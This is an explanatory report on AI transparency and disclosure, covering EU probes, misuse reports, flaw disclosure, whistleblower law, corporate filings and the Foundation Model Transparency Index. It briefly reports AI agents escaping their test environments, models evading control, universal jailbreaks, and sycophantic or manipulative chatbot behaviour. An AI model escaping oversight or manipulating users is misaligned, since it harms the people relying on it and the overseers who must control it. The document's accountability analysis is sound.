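The Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act in August, after the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, it emerged that the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agent incidents. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

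On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission wanted more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

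The research exemption will probably be central to any investigation. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and legal experts have questioned whether the AI Act covers such tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption protects the companies, European law will have a gap similar to California's, even though it defines incidents more broadly.

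Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission could fine the companies for giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation of a model, whatever it decides about the incidents themselves.

### Reports on misuse

Companies also publish accounts of people using their models to cause harm, such as Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe several cases from the September 2026 edition, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Others involved software in China for electronic warfare and suppressing air defences, and software in Yemen for weapons guidance and navigation.

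According to Allison-Hope and Wallace, Anthropic publishes these reports to help governments, security teams and other developers recognise similar activity. A developer that reads about a method can search for it among its own users. The cases also give lawmakers evidence of current misuse, which tests of what a model might do cannot provide.

The reports cover threats that Anthropic detected and disrupted, and the company chooses which of them to describe. Readers can learn that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is or how much of it Anthropic misses. If the next report contains twice as many cases from one country, the cause could be more misuse there, better detection or a change in which cases Anthropic chose to include.

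Anthropic could make the reports more informative by publishing the same few details each time, such as how many accounts it investigated, how many it closed and its criteria for selecting cases. Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend consistent methods and standard categories for corporate AI reporting in general, so that readers can compare companies and follow changes over time. Even with those details, outsiders could not easily count the misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

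SB 53 would not fill this gap, because it covers cyberattacks and certain crimes only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a person directs a model to carry out generally falls outside that part of the law, however large it is. The surveillance system in Mali would probably not have been reportable either, despite the number of people it affected.

### Reporting a flaw from outside

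An outside researcher who finds a problem with a model may have to break the company's rules to demonstrate it. To show that a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, for example, the researcher has to ask it for that help, which looks much like misuse. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

Companies can use three arrangements to encourage such reports. A disclosure policy explains where to send them and how the company will respond. A bug bounty offers payment for reporting specified kinds of flaws. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test the company's models in good faith. A company can adopt one of these without the others, so a researcher may be eligible for payment without clear legal protection.

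A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so it would not protect a researcher who broke into another firm's systems during a test. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation.

The right way to disclose a flaw depends on what kind of flaw it is. Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if it is reproducible and meets three further conditions:

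- People widely agree that the flaw is undesirable, and it has a clear definition.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term.
- A specific and feasible technical fix exists.

A universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects, can qualify. Transluce usually tells the developer first, which makes sense for these flaws because publishing early would help attackers while the developer was still working on a fix.

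Most problems with a model's conduct are what Transluce calls behavioural flaws, such as flattering users, manipulating them or responding badly to someone in a mental health crisis. If a chatbot tends to agree with users who have delusions, the developer may have no quick fix, and an attacker gains little from knowing about the problem. But users and their families could use the information immediately to choose a safer product.

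Transluce decides whether to warn the developer of such a flaw first by considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. This is sensible, but a fixed notice period would be more predictable for developers.

This distinction also makes bug bounties less useful for some flaws. A company can fairly easily pay for a jailbreak that its engineers can reproduce and block, but setting a price for the discovery that a model is slightly sycophantic is harder, especially if the company disputes that this is a flaw.

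Transluce may withhold from the developer some of the prompts that expose a flaw. If the developer had every prompt, it could block those wordings without fixing the underlying problem, and Transluce would have no new prompts to test the fix with. Transluce may also withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially for open models, because nobody can reliably fix copies already downloaded.

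Transluce may give no advance notice of flaws to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that have a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers, since they could otherwise learn about a serious flaw at the same time as attackers.

### Whistleblowers under SB 53

Employees may know about problems that no outsider could find. SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law together protect them, but the protection depends on their job and what they report. LawAI's analysis suggests the following results for four people at a frontier developer.

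| Person | Concern | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher on the staff | A model could help someone build a biological weapon, though the company has broken no law | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial |
| Salesperson on the staff | The same danger | Probably not |
| Salesperson on the staff | The company has lied about following its safety framework | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe it |
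| Contractor who tests models | Either concern | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |

The researcher is a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the term probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could read it more narrowly.

Covered employees can report a concern about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but journalists are not among the listed recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the company's directors. A director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the updates about that accusation.

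A covered employee who claims retaliation for a protected report first has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company then has to prove, to a higher standard, that it would have made the same decision anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation and pay the employee's legal fees, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's main safety duties.

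#### The dispute over the late amendments

The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 greatly weakened these protections. Earlier drafts had covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version also describes protections for employees and contractors. The change mattered because AI companies often use contractors to test their models.

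The amendments followed negotiations with industry, but it is not clear who asked for each change. Wiener said soon after the law passed that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy had backed earlier drafts and were disappointed by the result.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower version. Gandhi said that protecting more people might lead to more unfair use of the protections against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is weaker because SB 53 does not protect people who go to the press, and reports to the attorney general are exempt from the public records law. Extending the same protection to contractors would therefore not make a company's secrets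 public.

Wiener argued that the law was bold because it protected reports about unsafe practices that might not be illegal. That goes further than California's general whistleblower law, which covers only violations of the law. But the Public Press found that aviation, rail and motor industry laws already protected employees and contractors who reported safety hazards. California also had a similar law for health care.

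SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before it causes harm, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The Public Press goes too far in saying that the law does not protect such early reports. A stronger criticism is that the bar is too high, because the danger must reach the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they cannot estimate such a risk. By comparison, New York's existing law covers significant danger to even one person.

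To report agents leaving their test environments in May 2026, a safety researcher at OpenAI would have needed reasonable grounds to think the behaviour posed a catastrophic risk, and even experts disagreed about that after the breach. Any employee could have reported a suspected violation of SB 53, such as a misleading public statement or a failure to follow the company's framework, but an engineer might not have known the framework well enough to recognise a violation.

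The recipient of a report must also be able to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says the attorney general's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert, and argues that the office must be able to test a claim that a model has evaded control. Even with that expertise, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a developer change its behaviour.

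## Disclosure by companies that use AI built by others

A bank that runs its support chatbot on another firm's model is responsible for what the chatbot tells customers, but it has probably never seen the model's training data. It depends on its supplier for facts about the data and the safety tests. The supplier knows little about what the bank's customers ask or how often they get a wrong answer.

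| Fact | Supplier | Bank | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the training data contained | Knows in detail | Has the public summary and anything the contract adds | Can read the public summary if the bank names the model |
| How the model did in safety tests | Has the full results | Has the system card and any answers to its own questions | Can read the system card if the bank names the model |
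| What instructions and documents the bank gave the chatbot | Sees only what the contract allows | Knows | Does not know |
| How often the chatbot misstates the bank's fees | Does not know | Knows if it checks a sample of conversations | Knows only about their own conversation |
| What a wrong answer cost someone | Does not know | Knows if the customer complains | Knows |

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a transfer abroad is free, and the bank then charges £25. No system card could have covered this error, because the fee schedule came from the bank. The supplier can also change the error rate by replacing the model with a newer version, even if the bank changes nothing. The bank therefore needs notice of model changes from the supplier, which in turn needs the bank's reports of failures.

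Often a third company, a software vendor, builds the chatbot on a developer's model and sells it to the bank. The vendor then has to answer the bank's questions about a model it did not train either.

### What vendors tell public buyers

American local governments buy much of their AI from vendors that use AI built by others. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

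Two of the researchers scored the answers separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. An answer with little or no relevant information gets 1, a partial answer gets 2, and a specific one gets 3.

Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. On training data, 22 scored 1 and ten scored 2, which leaves seven with a 3. On testing, either 21 or 22 scored 1 (the paper gives both figures), and no answer about performance earned a 3. Answers about governance were often sparse. Some vendors left the box blank or supplied a broken link.

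One vendor of software that detects objects in city streets wrote that it had collected its training data "with proprietary methods" and had exceeded industry standards. This answer scored 1 because the vendor didn't say which streets or objects the data covered. A vendor of a writing assistant scored 3 for saying that it trained on a random sample of text from free, non-business accounts after removing identifying details. A city could use that information by making sure its staff used business accounts.

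Even the better answers on performance were hard to use. The vendor of an internal chatbot reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, but did not describe the test, so a buyer could not tell whether the questions were easy or hard. Its answer scored 2. Of the 21 forms with no results, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance.

The form's design explains part of this. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising and worry about competitors reading them. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the law that lets people request government records. Vendors that build on models such as GPT-4 often had no access to information about the original training data, so they could not have answered fully. Several interviewees suggested letting vendors pick a common foundation model from a list. Buyers could then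 at least look up the developer's own documents.

These vendors had chosen to join a scheme that promotes disclosure, so a typical vendor may well disclose less. But a vendor may tell a buyer more in confidence than it will put on a public form, so the scores are a poor guide to what a large bank could obtain under a contract. The scores measure how much detail an answer contains, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were true.

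Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to use the form to start a conversation, and to rely on audits, pilots or their own tests for a technical evaluation. A bank could test the chatbot on 500 real customer questions before signing a contract. If it answered 450 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be roughly 87% to 92%. This result would be more useful than a vendor's unexplained 90%, because the bank would know what the test had covered. If the vendor doesn't answer a question about training data, the bank has no comparable way to make up for it.

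### What companies tell investors

Listed companies have to tell investors about significant risks, and most large American ones now include AI. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), a release about research by the Conference Board, a business research group. The Conference Board (2025) had earlier put the figure at 72%, based on filings available by mid-August 2025. Vien (2025) reported in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* that companies were most worried about their reputations.

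Most of these statements probably give investors little information, judging by companies listed in the UK. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 of these companies' annual reports. In 2020, 2.8% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk. By 2025, 41.2% did, but the researchers classed the disclosure as substantive in only 4.3%. To count as substantive, a passage had to go beyond saying that AI "may impact our business" and describe a specific risk, with concrete details of the response, such as the cost and deadline for bringing three high-risk systems into line with the AI Act.

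Dependence on suppliers is the risk most relevant to the bank. In 2025, 12.2% of the reports mentioned AI risks from third parties or the supply chain, up from 0.3% in 2020. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with a human annotator's on 474 passages. The model found 97% of the passages the annotator had labelled as AI risk, and 82% of the passages it flagged had that label. The model and the annotator agreed much less on which kind of risk a passage described, so the supplier figure is less reliable than the overall one.

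Companies disclose much less about who is managing the risk. The shareholder adviser ISS reviewed more than 3,000 American companies and found that only 245 disclosed any board oversight of AI (cited in Morrison, 2026, *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*). Some of the others may have oversight that they do not disclose.

Actual AI failures almost never appear in company filings. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents involving American listed companies from a public database and searched each company's main filings from the 12 months after the incident.

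| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language covered both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases, and just one of the two in the rest.

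None of this shows that the companies broke the law, because they have to disclose only what is material to investors. More than half of the incidents involved Alphabet or Meta, which are so large that few single failures would affect their results. The incidents that companies did disclose tended to have large financial or legal consequences. Zillow, the property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving unit, Cruise. If a bank's chatbot misquoted fees to a few hundred customers, the error would be far too small to appear in the bank's annual report, so such reports will rarely contain evidence about deployed products.

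*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, define material AI incidents to include systematic model failures and major service outages. The proposal is based on the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents. It would help with large failures but would not give investors a count of small ones, which might be the first sign that a product was unreliable.

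### False claims about AI

Companies also mislead investors by exaggerating how much AI they use or how well it works, a practice known as AI washing. The SEC can punish this under ordinary rules against misleading statements. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over claims that they used AI in ways they did not.

The SEC's January 2025 case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants, is closer to the bank's position. The SEC found that Presto had failed to disclose that another company owned and ran the AI in its early units. It also found that Presto had claimed to remove the need for human order-takers when people were still stepping in on the great majority of orders. A deployer can therefore face regulatory action for implying that it built a system it only bought.

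Morrison (2026) notes that AI is also among the SEC's examination priorities for 2026. Companies are making more statements that could prove false. By 2024, companies in every S&P 500 industry mentioned AI in their annual reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026).

Enforcement against false claims does little about vague ones, such as "AI may affect our reputation," which are almost impossible to disprove. Regulators and shareholders can test a specific accuracy figure, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to say less about how well its AI works, even when the figures are good.

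### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed only some of the article's duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The main delay gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output in machine-readable form. It did not affect the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

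That duty falls on the provider of the AI system (the finished product), which may not be the company that developed the model inside it. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest the following results for the bank.

| What the bank does | Who must make sure customers are told |
|---|---|
| Builds a chatbot on a developer's model and runs it under the bank's name | The bank |
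| Uses a vendor's finished chatbot, unmodified and under the vendor's name | The vendor |
| Retrains a vendor's chatbot on its own data and runs it under the bank's name | The bank |
| Has staff who use AI to help draft replies, then review and send them | Nobody |

Customers must learn by the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with AI. A company can omit this notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they were dealing with AI, but the Commission wants authorities to read this exception narrowly. A bank still has the duty to disclose even if an employee could step into the conversation.

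Deployers have separate duties under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. A bank that uses software to detect anger in callers' voices must tell callers that the system is operating, but does not have to explain why. Deployers must also label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. The AI Office is responsible mainly when the same company provides both the model and the system. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

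A customer who sees the notice can ask for a human or check the fee elsewhere before making a transfer. The basic notice does not have to name the developer or give an error rate, so the customer may not be able to look up the model's system card or find out how often the chatbot is wrong.

### Whether disclosure costs trust

Companies have a reason to keep quiet about AI even when they use it well. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested whether learning that someone used AI makes people trust them less. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In the simplest comparisons, participants judged the same work with or without a statement that AI had helped produce it.

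Disclosing the use of AI consistently lowered trust. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when it disclosed that it had used AI in an advertisement, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using AI 20% less. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to participants seeing the use of AI as a less legitimate way to do the job. Trust still fell when the disclosure was reworded or made mandatory. The drop was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

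UVA Darden describes two experiments from 2022, by other researchers, in which people were less likely to believe news when told that AI had written it. These measured belief in an article, not trust in the person or company behind it, so they support the later finding without replicating it.

Neither set of experiments shows how much a bank would lose by labelling its chatbot. Many customers who open a chat window already expect a machine, unlike people who hire a designer. Lower trust measured in an experiment does not mean that customers would close their accounts. University of Arizona researchers say it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

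Being found out is worse. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. Suppose that disclosure costs a company an amount of trust *d*, exposure costs it *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. A company that cared only about trust would do better to stay silent whenever

*p* × *e* < *d*.

If exposure did twice as much harm as disclosure, for example, staying silent would do less harm on average as long as the chance of exposure was below 50%. A chatbot that writes three paragraphs in two seconds is easy to recognise, so the bank gains little by hiding it. An employee who quietly uses AI to draft letters to customers is much less likely to be found out.

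Fines give banks a financial reason to disclose their use of AI, and a rule that covers every bank keeps an honest one from losing customers to a competitor that hides its chatbot. But Article 50 does not cover AI-drafted letters that staff review and send themselves, and banks have the least reason to disclose their use of AI in those letters voluntarily.

The incentive can differ when the audience is a business or public buyer. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that sharing more with state and local governments had led to better opportunities. Those buyers already know that they are buying AI, so disclosure is not an unwelcome surprise, and they can reward a vendor's specific answer with the contract.

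## How an index scores companies' transparency

To compare developers' openness, outsiders need to ask them all the same questions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this for a selection of companies. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored 10 companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14, and Wan and colleagues scored 13 in December 2025. Their edition is still the latest on the index's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). A journal published their paper in 2026, with no new round of scoring.

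### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The 2025 edition has 100 indicators in three groups.

| Group | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 34 | Suppliers of licensed data, computing power, pay of data workers |
| The model itself | 30 | Size, risk tests, thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Use of the model | 36 | Number of users, reports of misuse, whistleblower policy |

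Each indicator is worth one point, with no half points, and a company's score is the total. A company can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information itself, for example by stating that a contract forbids it from publishing what it pays for data.

The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025, and seven agreed to write a report covering all 100 indicators. The researchers wrote reports for six others from the companies' public documents. They also had an AI agent search the same sources. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. People checked everything the agent retrieved and decided all the scores.

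Two researchers then independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies had a week to give a first response to their draft scores, and many followed up with emails and meetings. This stage raised the average score by almost 10 points, and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19.

The train-test overlap indicator covers how much of each benchmark was already in the model's training data. To score it, a researcher lists every capability benchmark for which the developer published a result, then looks for an overlap figure for each one and a description of how the developer measured it. If anything is missing, the score is 0.

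*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies this rule to Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta searched for eight-token sequences that appeared in both the training data and the tests, and published the results for its main benchmarks. It did not do this for every test, so Llama 3.1 scored 0, the same as a model with no overlap figures at all. All 13 companies in the 2025 index scored 0 under this rule, so readers cannot tell from the scores which came closest to meeting it.

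### The 2025 results

The average score was 41. Wan and colleagues give two different scores for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31). The table uses the higher scores, which are consistent with the published average.

| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
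| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Not scored in 2024 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Not scored in 2024 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | Researchers |

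The top three companies averaged 78, the next seven averaged 36 and the bottom three averaged 15. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part, and the researchers did not score them. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

Companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% on usage, 26% on computing and 29% on the model's impact. Only IBM named its suppliers of licensed data. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computation they had used in training and what the model had cost. No company gave detailed usage figures for its flagship model.

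Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage companies from describing their data and computing. Google gave competition as one reason for withholding its exact computing figures. IBM still earned all 34 points for resources, so companies can disclose this information. But IBM may have had less to lose, since its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total by its own account, a small fraction of the cost of a leading model.

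For an evaluation to count as reproducible, a company had to release its code and prompts. Few did, even among those that published their results.

| What the company tested | Published results | Published enough to repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 12 of 13 | 2 |
| Risks, before release | 4 of 13 | 1 |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | 3 of 13 | 0 |

IBM was the only company with a reproducible risk evaluation. The risk results in its report cover harms such as explicit content, discrimination and violence. Prompts on those subjects are much safer to publish than questions about making a biological weapon, so developers that test for the most severe dangers will find it harder to earn the reproducibility point.

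### How much transparency fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. These figures are a poor measure of how companies' behaviour changed, because each edition of the index differed from the one before.

The index used the same indicators in 2023 and 2024, but the researchers searched for public information themselves in the first edition, while companies wrote their own reports for the second. Companies could use these reports to publish facts for the first time, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If every new disclosure earned a point, the average score in 2024 would have been about 41 without them. Much of the new information concerned computing power, the enforcement of usage policies and whether people had been paid to create training data. On the last of these, several companies answered only that they had not used such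 labour.

The 2024 reports marked which answers were new, so readers could distinguish facts that a company had just released from facts that the researchers had overlooked a year earlier. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for instance, records that IBM had already published its training data size of 2.5 trillion tokens.

In 2025, the researchers rewrote most of the indicators. Nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were modified, split or merged. Several became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for almost any clear description of several abilities, but it now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

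The list of companies also changed, which explains most of the 17-point fall. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of 5 or 6 points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the five that left had averaged in the low to mid-60s.

Two of those nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, did not write their own reports in 2025. The average score of the seven that wrote their own reports in both years fell by only 1 or 2 points. Five of the seven lost points, but large gains by IBM and Writer almost offset those losses.

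Nine indicators did not change, so companies' results on them can be compared across years. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company gave this information for its 2025 model. Meta had previously disclosed the number and type of chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave the type and the total hours of use. Mistral lost its point for open weights because its new flagship model was closed, which is a change of business strategy more than a withdrawal of information.

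Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the 2025 indicators, all related to pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), to 41 open models or groups of models released over several years. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The score for DeepSeek's models fell from 6 points out of 24 to 3.

Meta named seven data sources for the first Llama model and gave the share of each, including 67% from Common Crawl. For the later Llama models in the study, it gave broader categories or descriptions. Islam and Zaman did not count an earlier document unless the developer stated that it still applied, so some of the losses may be unchanged facts that developers did not repeat. Older models also had more time to accumulate documentation. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both researchers checked all of them.

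The evidence supports a real decline at several important companies, particularly Meta and OpenAI, but not a general fall of 17 points. Over a longer period, the average score of the six companies in all three editions rose, from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, and their order almost reversed. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66.

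### The advantage of writing your own report

Companies that wrote their own 2025 reports scored an average of 54, compared with 25 for companies whose reports were written by the researchers. A company can look up the answer to a question about its staff structure or data suppliers, while an outsider can only record that no answer is public. The difference was greatest on the indicators about resources. On 59% of those, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points.

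Companies that agree to write a report may also be more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators for things anyone could find if they existed, such as open weights, a change log or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports earned an average of 4.6 of the six points, and the others earned 3.5. This gap is proportionally smaller than the gap in overall scores, which suggests that the reporting process itself raises scores, though it is hard to say by how much with so few companies.

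Participation also makes it harder to compare kinds of company. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, but this does not explain the whole difference, since Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote theirs and averaged 36.

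Business customers have a stronger reason to demand information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. IBM uses its openness to attract these customers. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, one of the company's researchers describes its pitch as "Here is how the sausage is made".

The five developers with open flagship models averaged 50, compared with 35 for the eight with closed ones. IBM and AI21 Labs are responsible for that lead, since the other three open developers scored below the closed developers' average. Writer, which did not release its model's weights, came second overall.

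### IBM's 95 and other measures

IBM leads the index, although the AI Accountability Lab lists four of its EU training data summaries as missing. The two findings are compatible because Wan and colleagues scored one flagship model, Granite 3.3, and accepted answers written for the index, while the EU duty applies to each model.

IBM had already compiled much of what the EU template requires. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company names its largest public datasets, four suppliers of licensed data, its web crawler and the models that generated its synthetic data. IBM would still need to list the main websites it had crawled. If the Lab's preliminary list is right, a company can come first in a transparency index and still miss a legal deadline for disclosing much of the same information.

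IBM earned three points by stating that it had not acquired new data made by people: one for the sources of such data, one for the instructions given to workers and one for their pay and conditions. That information is useful, but a developer that hires thousands of annotators has to reveal where they work and how it treats them, or at least state that it does not know, to get the same points.

A point means that a company's answer meets the criterion, not that the answer is true. IBM Research says it trained small add-ons for its models on data made by people at a supplier, Defined.ai. This may be consistent with what IBM told the index, because the add-ons may not have been part of the flagship model, but the published score does not show whether it is.

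It can also be unclear which model an answer describes. IBM received its point for training computation with a figure for Granite 3.0, although the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model scored. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of how code-generating models are documented, points out that scores for a whole developer or project generally do not show whether a document describes the particular model under review.

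The same model can score very differently on other measures. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. The next table compares its results for two models with the AI Accountability Lab's first grades and with Islam and Zaman's scores.

| What the score covers | Apertus | Microsoft's Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
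| AI Act documentation (*MÖVE*) | 90% | 74% |
| Public training data document (AI Accountability Lab) | 93% | 33% |
| Pretraining (Islam and Zaman) | 63% | 29% |

Apertus was better documented than Phi-4 on all three measures, but the measures differ widely on how much Microsoft disclosed. *MÖVE* allows two points per question, so a partial answer can earn credit, while Islam and Zaman give nothing unless an answer is complete. A company that advertised Phi-4 as "74% transparent" would be quoting a real score, but buyers could not interpret it without seeing the questions.

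Stanford's AI institute, which houses the index, has partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. According to Wan and colleagues, the partnerships did not affect the results, the scores were final before Klyman moved, and a colleague reviewed his work. IBM scored 95, and its answers and scores are public, so readers can check them.

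### What equal weighting hides

Every indicator counts the same, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for describing its training data well enough for others to recreate it. Two companies can also get almost the same score by disclosing very different things.

| Share of points earned | OpenAI (35 overall) | DeepSeek (32 overall) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0% | 44% |
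| Basic information about the model | 0% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 0% |

OpenAI and DeepSeek got the same result on only 53 of the 100 indicators. That means they both earned a point on just 10:

35 + 32 − (2 × 10) = 47 indicators on which they differed.

DeepSeek's disclosures are more useful for studying the cost of training, and OpenAI's are more useful for assessing the danger of misuse, but readers couldn't tell this from the total scores.

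A stable total can also hide changes over time. Islam and Zaman gave 17 out of 24 points to both OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which are open models. Between the two releases, the developer gained three points, including one for describing the subjects covered in its data, and lost three others, including one for disclosing the amount of computation.

The choice of weights affects the ranking less. If each of the index's 15 main topics counted equally, no company would move more than one place. A more selective weighting would have a larger effect. Anthropic came fourth overall but would rank much lower on data and computing alone, because it earned at most three of the 34 points for resources.

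### Why the largest companies are in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored from 31 to 46 and ranked between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. They found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

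The explanation is plausible but untested, and it fits Meta badly. Meta had the highest score of any company in 2023, then lost almost half its points between 2024 and 2025. The other four companies' answers also resemble one another more than they resemble Meta's. DeepSeek and Alibaba ended up in the same part of the ranking without joining the Forum or writing reports.

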